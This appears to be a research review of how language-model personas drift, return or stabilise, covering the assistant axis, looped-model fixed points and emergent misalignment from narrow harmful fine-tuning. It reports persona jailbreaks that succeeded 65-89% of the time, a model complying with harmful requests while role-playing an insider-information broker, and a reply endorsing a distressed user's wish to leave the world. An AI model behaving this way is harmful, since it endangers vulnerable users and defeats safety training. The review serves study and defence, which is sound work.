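A model's persona can be the default assistant or a role from a developer or user. Personas often shift in long conversations, and the default assistant often comes back. But in the known cases, something in the input brought it back, such as a run of ordinary questions or a change in the instructions. There is little evidence so far that a model returns to a persona by itself.

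Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to talk like a pirate. If it still does so after 50 messages, the persona has held. If it slowly starts to sound like an ordinary assistant, the persona has drifted. If a user gets it to talk like a lawyer for a few turns and it then goes back to talking like a pirate without a reminder, the persona has returned. Only a return is evidence that the persona is an attractor, since a persona that holds may simply not have been disturbed.

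### Drift away from an assigned role

Developers usually assign a chatbot's role in the system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested how long the prompt's influence lasts. They gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different system prompts and let them talk for eight rounds. To test a copy in a given round, they replaced the message it had received with a test question and scored the answer with a short program. For the prompt "Always reply in French", the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

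The scores, averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, fell markedly within the eight rounds. The copy also began to follow its partner's instructions, so it was moving partly toward its partner's role as well as toward the default assistant.

Li and colleagues suspect that the system prompt loses influence as the transcript grows. In one attention head of a smaller LLaMA model, the share of attention on the prompt dropped sharply from turn to turn. This shows that the prompt's influence and its share of attention decline together, but not that one causes the other.

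*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence that models forget a user's constraints over many turns and revert to their default responses. Drifting from the assigned role is then also a return to the default assistant. To tell whether the default attracts the model or the role merely fades, researchers would need to test whether models given very different roles all end up behaving the same way.

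Newer models also change in long conversations, but not gradually. For *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), volunteers donated 57 long sessions with AI coding agents. The researchers copied each transcript at several points and added a question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" to each copy. A judging model then scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the assistant's usual reserved manner. As a control, the same models answered after meaningless filler text of equal length.

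In a session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real transcript than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 points lower. In an extension from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

Across all the sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Shuffled and unrelated transcripts had a similar effect, so the models seem to adapt their tone to the kind of text they are reading rather than drifting further with each turn. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the average gap was only 0.165 points and five judging models disagreed even about its direction.

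A reminder of about 78 tokens raised nearly all the scores close to the maximum. But the reminder includes the sentence "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which practically gives the answer to a question about a favorite programming language. This result shows that the models follow a new instruction, not that they return to a persona.

### An axis from assistant to ghost

The tone of an answer is a rough measure of persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a measure inside the network. They used three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and proceeded as follows:

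1. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and asked 240 questions under each prompt. This gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. A judging model picked out the answers that were in character. For these, the researchers averaged the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally for each token, at a middle layer.
3. They did the same for answers that the model gave as its normal self.
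4. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the normal self. The result is a direction in the space of activations, which they call the assistant axis.

The position of any later answer along this axis is a single number that shows how assistant-like the model's internal state is.

The axis also closely matches the direction in which the roles differ most. The default assistant is near one end, close to evaluators and consultants, while ghosts and bards are near the other. The order of the roles was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

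Part of this structure exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models toward the assistant end, the models' self-descriptions more often cast them as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant partly from helpful human characters already present in the base model.

Pushing the post-trained models the other way weakened their identity as an AI. Qwen, in the role of a debugger, introduced itself as a software developer called Alex Carter. With a stronger push, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose, like the endings of some of Claude's conversations with itself. Ko and Geiping suggest that a model without a human partner moves toward the character that training reinforced most. If Claude has a similar axis, the bliss state might instead be far from that character, but testing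 this would require measuring Claude's activations during such a conversation.

### What moves a model along the axis?

Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The three models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

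The embedding of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variance in the next answer's position but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous answer. The researchers conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and not on the model's previous position.

If that is right, a model's earlier drift has little effect on its current persona. The model drifts because the user keeps sending the kind of message that moves it, and it returns when the messages change. But users also react to the model's earlier answers. A distressed user may write more desperately after the model has drifted, so the user's message partly reflects the model's previous position. Sending an identical message after many different conversations would separate the effect of the message from the effect of the model's previous position.

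Another of their experiments suggests that the earlier position does matter. Qwen first answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request. The further its first answer was from the assistant end, the more often it complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the role prompt was still in the context when Qwen gave its second answer, so the prompt could explain both the first answer's position and the compliance.

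To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis. At each of several layers, the program changes the activations *h* to

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the assistant axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along it, and *τ* is the minimum position. If *τ* is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 units in the assistant direction. If the position is 8, nothing changes.

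They tested the limit on jailbreak prompts that assigned the model a harmful persona to get around its safety training. Without the limit, these prompts worked 65–89% of the time, depending on the model. The limit reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four tests of ability. A reduction of that size still leaves between a quarter and about a third of these attacks working. The limit also helped in conversations that had gone wrong without any attack. In one, Llama's original reply endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but its reply with the limit identified the signs of serious distress.

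These results show that the position on the axis affects behavior. They are not evidence of a restoring pull, because the program changes the position.

The paper's evidence for an "Assistant attractor" is a single conversation. Qwen's position dropped after a jailbreak prompt made it play a broker of inside information. Questions about the broker's invented background kept the position low, while requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, raised it. The position eventually returned to the normal range, and Qwen refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, after consistently complying with earlier harmful requests.

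The jailbreak was still in the transcript, so its effect had clearly weakened. But the user's ordinary questions pushed the model toward the assistant end, as they do in any conversation. To show a return, an experimenter would have to follow the jailbreak with messages that favor neither persona and compare the result with conversations without a jailbreak.

### The agent that was no longer Paul

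A larger experiment began with an accident in February 2026, when an always-on agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, told its user that Paul was someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to a software fault. The program sent the description of Paul only when a session started, so when the session resumed, the model could still read the old conversation but no longer had the instruction to be Paul.

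Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault deliberately. Each session received between 1 and 15 automatic check-in messages, followed by a message from a human.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Paul's prompt missing after the first turn | 37 of 40 sessions failed |
| Paul's prompt present on every turn | 0 of 20 failed |
| Prompt missing, but a rich human conversation instead of check-ins | 0 of 20 treated Paul as someone else |
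| Prompt restored before the human's message | 10 of 10 answered as Paul |

In a failed session, the agent treated Paul as another person, didn't recognize that the user was talking to it, or sent the code meant for automatic check-ins. One check-in was enough to cause this, and 15 had no worse an effect, so the persona did not fade gradually. The human conversations show that a transcript can sometimes maintain a persona without the prompt, at least for another turn.

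The change didn't always show in an agent's manner, so a study that judged personas only by tone would have missed it. When the human's message didn't mention Paul by name, the agents replied normally, but all ten said they were Claude when asked directly. Among agents that had resumed normal conversation after the user corrected them, only 1 of 18 still spoke as Paul, compared with all 17 agents whose prompt had never been missing.

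The results look like a return to the default assistant, and Fraile Navarro interprets them that way, but there are two reasons for caution. First, removing the prompt changes the conditions under which the conversation runs, rather than disturbing the conversation under fixed conditions. Second, another system prompt, about 27,000 characters long and belonging to the underlying coding software, was still in place. The agents may have taken their identity from that prompt rather than from their training. Renaming the coding assistant in that prompt would show which it was.

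### Does drift settle at an equilibrium?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift doesn't grow without limit but settles at a level where opposing influences balance. At each turn, they compare the test model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which reads the same conversation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is *D*(*t*), and they describe its course as

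*D*(*t*+1) = *D*(*t*) + *g*(*D*(*t*)) + *η*(*t*) − *δ*(*t*)

The function *g* is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, *η* is noise, and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. To estimate the tendency, they fit a line to the changes:

*D*(*t*+1) − *D*(*t*) = *a* + *b* · *D*(*t*) + noise

This is another form of the linear model of return. The equilibrium is at −*a*/*b*, and 1 + *b* is the fraction of a deviation that remains at the next turn.

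In the main test, models had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points for eight turns while the user increasingly asked for a chatty style. In some runs, the researchers repeated the original rules at turns 3 and 6.

| Model | Reminders | *b* | Carried over, 1 + *b* | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
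| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

Every slope is negative, which the paper takes as evidence of a restoring force. But independent numbers, such as rolls of a die, would also give a negative slope. For a die, the fitted line has a slope of −1 and an equilibrium at 3.5, and it explains half of the variance in the changes. The six fits in the study explain 53% on average, and three of the slopes are within 0.05 of −1. So random variation in the divergence around a fixed average fits the data at least as well as a restoring force does.

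The last row contradicts the claim. If each deviation were multiplied by −1.44 every turn, deviations would switch sign and grow by 44% per turn, and the equilibrium would be unstable. This result is probably due to the small sample. Each line seems to be based on only seven points, since eight turns contain seven changes and seven points can produce every rank correlation in the paper.

Another problem is that the reference model reads the same conversation as the test model, so if both gradually become chattier, the distance between them can stay constant while both drift away from the instructions. The table also lists an equilibrium of 1.8 for GPT-4.1, although a model compared with itself under identical conditions should have a divergence of zero, and the paper elsewhere puts this figure below 0.05.

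Reminders helped in a more realistic test, in which the models played customers of shops and airlines. When the researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, average divergence fell by 6–12% and a judging model's scores rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, however, Llama-3.1-70B's estimated equilibrium divergence rose with reminders.

In some of the customer conversations, the divergence dropped after a reminder and later rose again. This is the closest the study comes to testing for return, because the reminder moves the model and the following turns show whether it goes back. Measuring how often and how fast the divergence rises again would give better evidence about an equilibrium than the fitted lines do.

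### Can a good character turn bad for good?

Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) predicts that the assistant is not the stable character. The effect is named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. According to the post, training a model to have some quality makes the opposite easier to bring out, partly because stories often pair a hero with a villain who has the reverse traits. Once a model has a detailed description of the hero, specifying the villain takes little extra information.

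*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* separates this from a stronger claim in the same post, that the villains are attractor states. The stronger claim rests on viewing a polite chatbot as a mixture of a sincerely polite character and a rude one who is pretending. A rude reply permanently rules out the sincere character, but a polite reply doesn't rule out the rude one, because the pretender is polite too. The mixture can therefore collapse into the rude character but never into the polite one, so on this argument a long enough conversation should end in rudeness.

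The last step doesn't follow. Suppose the model starts with a 90% probability that the character is sincere and a 10% probability that it is a pretender who is rude in one reply out of ten. Each polite reply is weak evidence of sincerity, so after 20 polite replies the probability of a pretender has dropped to 1.3%. If the model updates its probabilities correctly, at most 10% of conversations turn rude, however long they last. A comment on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* makes a similar objection, using one program that writes random digits and another that writes only zeros.

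The prediction would hold if polite characters could turn rude and rude ones never reformed, but villains in stories do sometimes reform. If both changes were equally likely on each turn, about half of the conversations would be polite at any given time in the long run.

The post's evidence consists of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile and never became friendly again. These came from a list of examples of the chatbot behaving badly, which is unlikely to include recoveries. Qwen refused requests after acting as a broker of inside information, which is evidence against bad personas being permanent. However, that persona came from a jailbreak and didn't emerge spontaneously.

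No published experiment seems to have tested the asymmetry directly. A test could start some conversations with a polite assistant and others with a rude one, continue both with the same neutral messages, and count how often each changes into the other. The conjecture predicts many changes from polite to rude and almost none in the other direction.

### Stability under further training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. Some researchers explain it by saying that the model adopts a malicious persona, and ask whether that persona is a stable result of training.

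Stability under training differs from stability within a conversation, because training changes the model itself, while a conversation changes only the text the model responds to.

| | Conversation | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| State | The transcript | The model's weights |
| What changes it | Each new message | Each adjustment to fit the training examples |
| Disturbance | An inserted message | A different set of examples |
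| Evidence of return | Later replies regain the earlier character | Later versions of the model regain the earlier behavior |

A model may go back to its old behavior after a little retraining and still drift in every long conversation, so a persona can be stable under retraining without being stable within a conversation.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that Soligo and colleagues found broad misalignment much easier to reach than narrow misalignment, as measured by efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights fits the examples well, and stable if further small changes barely worsen that fit. On this view, becoming harmful in general is simpler for a model than becoming harmful only when someone asks about money.

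Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the training steps, which can move a model from one solution to another. No version both fit the examples equally well and behaved substantially better elsewhere. This is consistent with a broad solution that is easy to reach, but the search covered only one model and one dataset. The researchers also note that different versions may have reached different solutions that were all misaligned.

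The malicious persona may not be a single state, either. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the training examples. The further a prompt was from the examples, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer for each combination, so individual answers are harder to predict. Still, a model that had completely changed character should be about equally harmful on all the prompts. When the researchers prompted a model to act as an evil character, distance from the examples made no such difference.

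They also rewrote the training examples without changing their content, turning advice into code or code into advice. This cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. The internal direction associated with misalignment was similar for models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical) but unrelated for models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Different training data seem to produce different kinds of misaligned model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one persona attracts them all.

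Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, came closer to testing return by training a Qwen model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The model's apparent resistance to the second round of bad advice came from the data, in which the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. With those answers, about 40 good examples were enough to restore good behavior and the second round hardly affected it, which suggested that good behavior was the stable state. After the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

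Even the quick recovery would not have shown that good behavior attracts the model, because training on good examples pushes it in that direction. A better test would be to misalign a model and then continue training it on neutral text, such as encyclopedia articles. Rao and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues which suggests that fine-tuned models tend to revert toward the behavior they learned in pretraining. If that applies here, neutral training might weaken both the misaligned persona and the helpful assistant.

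## Are there attractors inside the network?

Models built to apply the same layers many times do have attractors inside the network. Their internal states often settle, and in the examples tested they follow the same course from different starting points. In ordinary language models, researchers mostly use "attractor" for internal states that resemble one another, and the evidence that a state returns after being disturbed is much weaker. None of the works reported here shows that an internal attractor causes a repeated phrase, a recurring topic or a persona.

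The vocabulary of attractors has an advantage inside the network, where researchers can compute how fast a small disturbance grows or fades. They can do this because activations, unlike text, which changes by whole tokens, are lists of numbers that can change by any small amount, and anyone with the model's weights knows the exact rule that turns one list into the next. In the calculator example, the slope of the cosine curve gave the rate. For lists of numbers, the slope is replaced by the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output number responds to a small change in each input number.

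### Models that repeat their own layers

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes each token's activations once through a stack of different layers. A looped model passes them through the same few layers repeatedly before producing a token. These repeated layers correspond almost exactly to the calculator's key, and the activations to its display.

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. The loop starts from random numbers and receives the input again on every pass. The researchers ran 128 passes on a few examples. The activations for many tokens approached a fixed point. Those for the "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette fell into an orbit, and those for the word "wrong" in another prompt kept drifting in one direction. The same patterns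 appeared from several random starts, which is the first test of an attractor.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that orbits were rare. On a set of school mathematics problems, only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. The share rose to 0.14% with the long persona prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots. These figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye. They counted a token as having reached a fixed point if its state had a similarity of at least 0.95 to the final state on 90% of passes, so a small enough orbit would also count as a fixed point.

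A loop can reach a fixed point while its state still changes from layer to layer. Suppose a loop has two layers, one that halves a number and one that adds 1. If the number starts at 2, the first layer always outputs 1 and the second always outputs 2, so the number is the same after every pass. Blayney and colleagues prove that each layer has its own fixed value in any loop that reaches a fixed point, and they observed such cycles in trained models.

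Three of the four models they compared settled:

| Model | Passes in training | Rereads the input on each pass | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro | 4 | No | No, it keeps drifting |

Rereading the input seems to matter most for stability. Among untrained models with random weights, none was stable without it, and adding it made most designs stable, though those using Ouro's way of rescaling activations remained unstable. Settling can therefore come from the architecture before the model has learned anything.

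For some of these models, they also estimated how quickly disturbances shrink. The spectral radius of a linear rule is the factor by which each application eventually multiplies a typical disturbance. It was 0.48 for the linear part of Retrofitted Llama's update, so that part alone would eventually shrink a disturbance by about half on each pass. The calculation leaves out the rest of the update, so it doesn't prove that the whole loop is stable.

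Blayney and colleagues tested how this factor affects the model's output by training small versions of Parcae with it fixed at values between 0.25 and 1. They trained the models with at most 16 passes, then ran them for up to 128. With the factor at 1, the activations kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond 16 passes. At 0.25, both remained stable. Because the researchers set the factor themselves, this is evidence that stability inside the loop causes reliable predictions at greater depth. The result is about accuracy, not what the model tends to write about.

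### Settling on a wrong answer

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats reaching a stable fixed point as a sign that the reasoning is complete. However, a stable state can also translate into an incorrect solution, in which case further passes preserve the error. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls such states "spurious fixed points".

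A model can also answer well without settling. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (Inui, Konishi and Kawahara, 2026) considers loops whose states keep moving within a limited region. For example, if the probability of "yes" alternates between 0.9 and 0.3, the answer depends on whether the program stops after an odd or an even pass. The paper's method instead uses the long-run average, here 0.6. In some settings, models trained this way reached a fixed point less often than earlier models but were still highly accurate.

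Some developers now deliberately build attractors into their models. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes one design that stops when its state stops changing, and another that learns to make correct solutions stable and searches for them from several starting states. The paper's own proposal ignores a certain kind of rotation in the activations. The raw state keeps rotating while the rest converges, so here too, whether the loop has settled depends on what is measured.

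Each of these fixed points arises while the model computes a single token in a particular text. Once the model has picked that token, the loop runs again on the longer text. A model could therefore reach a fixed point for every token and still write a story that never settles into a stable pattern.

### When every layer is different

Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary transformer, has 32 layers with different weights and uses each layer once per token. Because no rule is repeated, there is no fixed point in the usual sense, nor a long run of steps in which to approach one.

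Different inputs can end up close together without an attractor. For example, rounding to the nearest hundred turns both 389 and 412 into 400 in one step. To justify the term "attractor", researchers would have to show that successive layers keep correcting deviations.

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) argues that the layers act together like a repeated contraction, a mapping that brings points closer together each time it is applied. Chytas and Singh gave 28 prompts to Llama, seven for each of four fictional worlds. "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" share almost no keywords, but their activations were close together at layer 24. Programming languages formed clusters at layer 19 and literature at layer 18.

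One study treats the average activation across prompts about a concept as that concept's attractor. Translating the average for *The Lord of the Rings* into tokens gave top results that included "Tolkien" and "Auckland", a reference to where the films were made. The average evidently carries information about the concept, but this doesn't show that it is an attractor, because any set of related prompts has an average activation, whether or not activations move toward it.

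To support the stronger claim, Chytas and Singh fit a simple map to each concept and apply it several times to get from the first activations to the later ones. They constrain this map to be contractive, so its contraction isn't a finding. Fitting a separate map for each concept also leaves out the most important feature of competing attractors, which is that the starting point determines which one is reached. Repeatedly applying a contractive map brings every starting point to the same place, so the Tolkien map would eventually move the activations for a question about Python to the Tolkien cluster too. A single map that sorted new prompts into the right clusters would be much better evidence.

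The number of attractors also depends on how closely one looks. English text formed two clusters when the researchers combined datasets written in different styles, and Python programs split into clusters by how the programmer had organized the code. Chytas and Singh interpret clusters within clusters as a sign of fractal structure, but the nesting could also arise because ordinary categories have subcategories.

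Their interventions show that these averages can affect what a model writes. Subtracting the average for toxic text at layer 16 reduced a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7, though the rewritten text also shared less wording with the reference text. Adding the average for another programming language made the model translate code without being instructed to. But the program applied the toxicity change at every token, so this experiment can't show whether the activations return once the change stops.

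### Pushing the activations and letting go

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, came closer to that test. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." and projected its activations onto the plane formed by the two directions in which they vary most. At a chosen layer, they moved the activations to a point on a grid in this plane and followed them through the next few layers.

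When pushed at layer 7, 15 or 23, the activations tended to return toward their undisturbed path. When pushed at layer 0, they often ended far from it, and pushes at layer 31 led to even larger deviations. The layer 31 result provides little evidence about stability, because that is the final layer and the activations have almost no time to recover. Fernando and Guitchounts cautiously compare the behavior to a "pseudo-attractor".

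The main uncertainty is what the activations returned to. A position on the plane is only two numbers, while the activations for each token consist of 4,096. If nearly all texts follow a similar path across this plane, a disturbed run could rejoin the path without recovering anything specific to its prompt. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest swapping activations between inputs as a next step. Checking which prompt's path the swapped activations then follow would show whether a run returns to a path specific to its prompt or to one that most texts share.

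*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) examined all directions by computing exact Jacobians for three models. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows how a small change at the start of the network affects the end. In Llama, the surviving changes were concentrated in the equivalent of about seven directions out of 4,096. In OLMo 3 7B, the figure fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterward, so training created much of this narrowing.

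This is different from attraction to a point, which would require disturbances in every direction to shrink. The figure of seven only measures how unevenly the effects are spread. If one disturbance grows a thousandfold while all others stay the same size, almost the entire effect lies in one direction, even though no disturbance has shrunk. A model can therefore be insensitive to most small changes and very sensitive to a few.

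### Why attention might bring tokens together

Attention gives a theoretical reason to expect convergence, because it mixes each token's activations with those of other tokens. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats tokens as points on a sphere and layers as moments in time. In the simplest version, each token moves toward an average of all the tokens, weighted in proportion to exp(*β* · similarity). With enough layers, all the tokens in a text converge to one point.

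Tokens first form a few clusters, which can last a very long time when *β* is large. Suppose two clusters each contain one token, and the two tokens are at right angles, so that their similarity is 0 while each has a similarity of 1 to itself. With *β* = 1, each token gives the other 1/(1 + *e*), or 27%, of its attention. With *β* = 9, it gives only 0.012%, so the clusters initially approach each other about 2,000 times more slowly. The clusters are metastable states, and they may never merge in a model with a few dozen layers.

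The proofs use a much simpler network than a real transformer:

| In the idealized model | In an ordinary language model |
|---|---|
| The same weights at every layer | Different weights at every layer |
| Attention and a simple rescaling only | Feed-forward layers as well, which transform each token separately |
| Unlimited depth | Usually a few dozen layers |
| Each token attends to all the others | Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens |

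An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), shows that the weights also affect where tokens gather. Depending on one of the weight matrices, the rescaled tokens approach the corners of a solid shape, a set of up to three parallel planes, or other forms.

Their example of a real language model is ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer. The tokens of one Wikipedia paragraph became more alike over its 24 layers, and more so when the researchers doubled the number of layers. This agrees with the theory, but ALBERT is in effect a looped model, so it meets the assumption that most language models don't.

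Complete collapse looks less likely in later work that relaxes some of the other assumptions. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that tokens still collapse to one cluster if they attend only to earlier ones, but reports that simulations seldom reach that point. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026) constructs weights that keep a later token stably separate from the first. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) shows in a simplified model that a trained feed-forward layer can let tokens leave their cluster near the end of the network.

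This theory also describes convergence among the tokens within one text, whereas Chytas and Singh compare activations from different prompts. The tokens in each of two texts could collapse to a single point without the two points being close to each other.

### Chaos in a chain of reasoning

If nearby states move apart instead of together, the system may be chaotic. The Lyapunov exponent measures the rate. If the gap between two runs is *d*(0) at the start and *d*(*t*) after *t* steps, the average exponent over that time is

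*λ* = (1/*t*) · ln(*d*(*t*)/*d*(0))

A gap that doubles at each step grows from 0.001 to 0.008 in three steps, so *λ* is (ln 8)/3 = ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. If the gap halves at each step, *λ* is about −0.69. In a chaotic system, *λ* is positive for very small gaps over the long run, but the states stay within a limited region and never settle into a cycle.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for this behavior in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added tiny random changes, about 0.0004 in total size, to a prompt's embeddings. They used greedy decoding and compared the final layer's activations between runs at each token.

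In about 90% of pairs, the two runs first produced the same tokens. During this time, the gap between their activations could shrink, which gives a negative exponent. When the runs then produced different tokens, the gap jumped. Because the gap grew in jumps, Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a robust overall exponent. They propose the number of tokens before the first difference as a better measure.

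They conclude that the model shows signs of chaos, but near-ties between tokens can explain the jumps. If two tokens have scores of 5.0001 and 5.0000, a change of 0.0002 can reverse their order, after which the model continues a different text. If the order stays the same, picking a token discards the change. Greedy decoding with a fixed window must also eventually enter a cycle, so chaos could at most describe the part of a run before the cycle begins.

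Another experiment supports the view that attention carries the disturbance forward. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With very short attention spans, they separated almost immediately. With medium spans, the disturbed prompt fell outside the span before it had changed any token, so the runs stayed identical. With long spans, the runs separated, but later than with very short ones.

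Two runs could diverge at the tenth token and still reach the same solution to a mathematics problem. The wording would then be sensitive to small changes, but the answer would be stable. Jaca and colleagues measured distances between activations and between sentences, and their example prompts ask for long explanations with no single correct answer.

### What would connect an internal state to behavior?

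An ordinary transformer computes its activations from the transcript, so an internal state can't preserve a persona independently of it. An internal state could still help explain why many different transcripts lead to the same kind of reply, if their activations enter a common region that makes that reply more likely.

Researchers have found components that contribute to repetition, such as induction heads and repetition neurons, and moving activations along the assistant axis changes a model's persona. This shows that internal components and activations influence behavior, but not that the internal state returns after a disturbance. The experiments that measured whether activations return didn't test whether that return was linked to a particular phrase, topic or persona.

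A single experiment could cover both. Suppose one run is repeating a sentence and another is writing ordinary text. A researcher could copy the activations for one token from the first run into the second, then let the second run continue. As a control, the researcher could copy activations from an unrelated text instead. If the second run wrote one word of the repeated sentence and then returned to its own subject, the copied activations would have influenced only a single choice. If it began to repeat the sentence, the researcher could edit the resulting text and recompute all the activations from it. If the loop still continued, the text would be sustaining it, regardless of what had started it.
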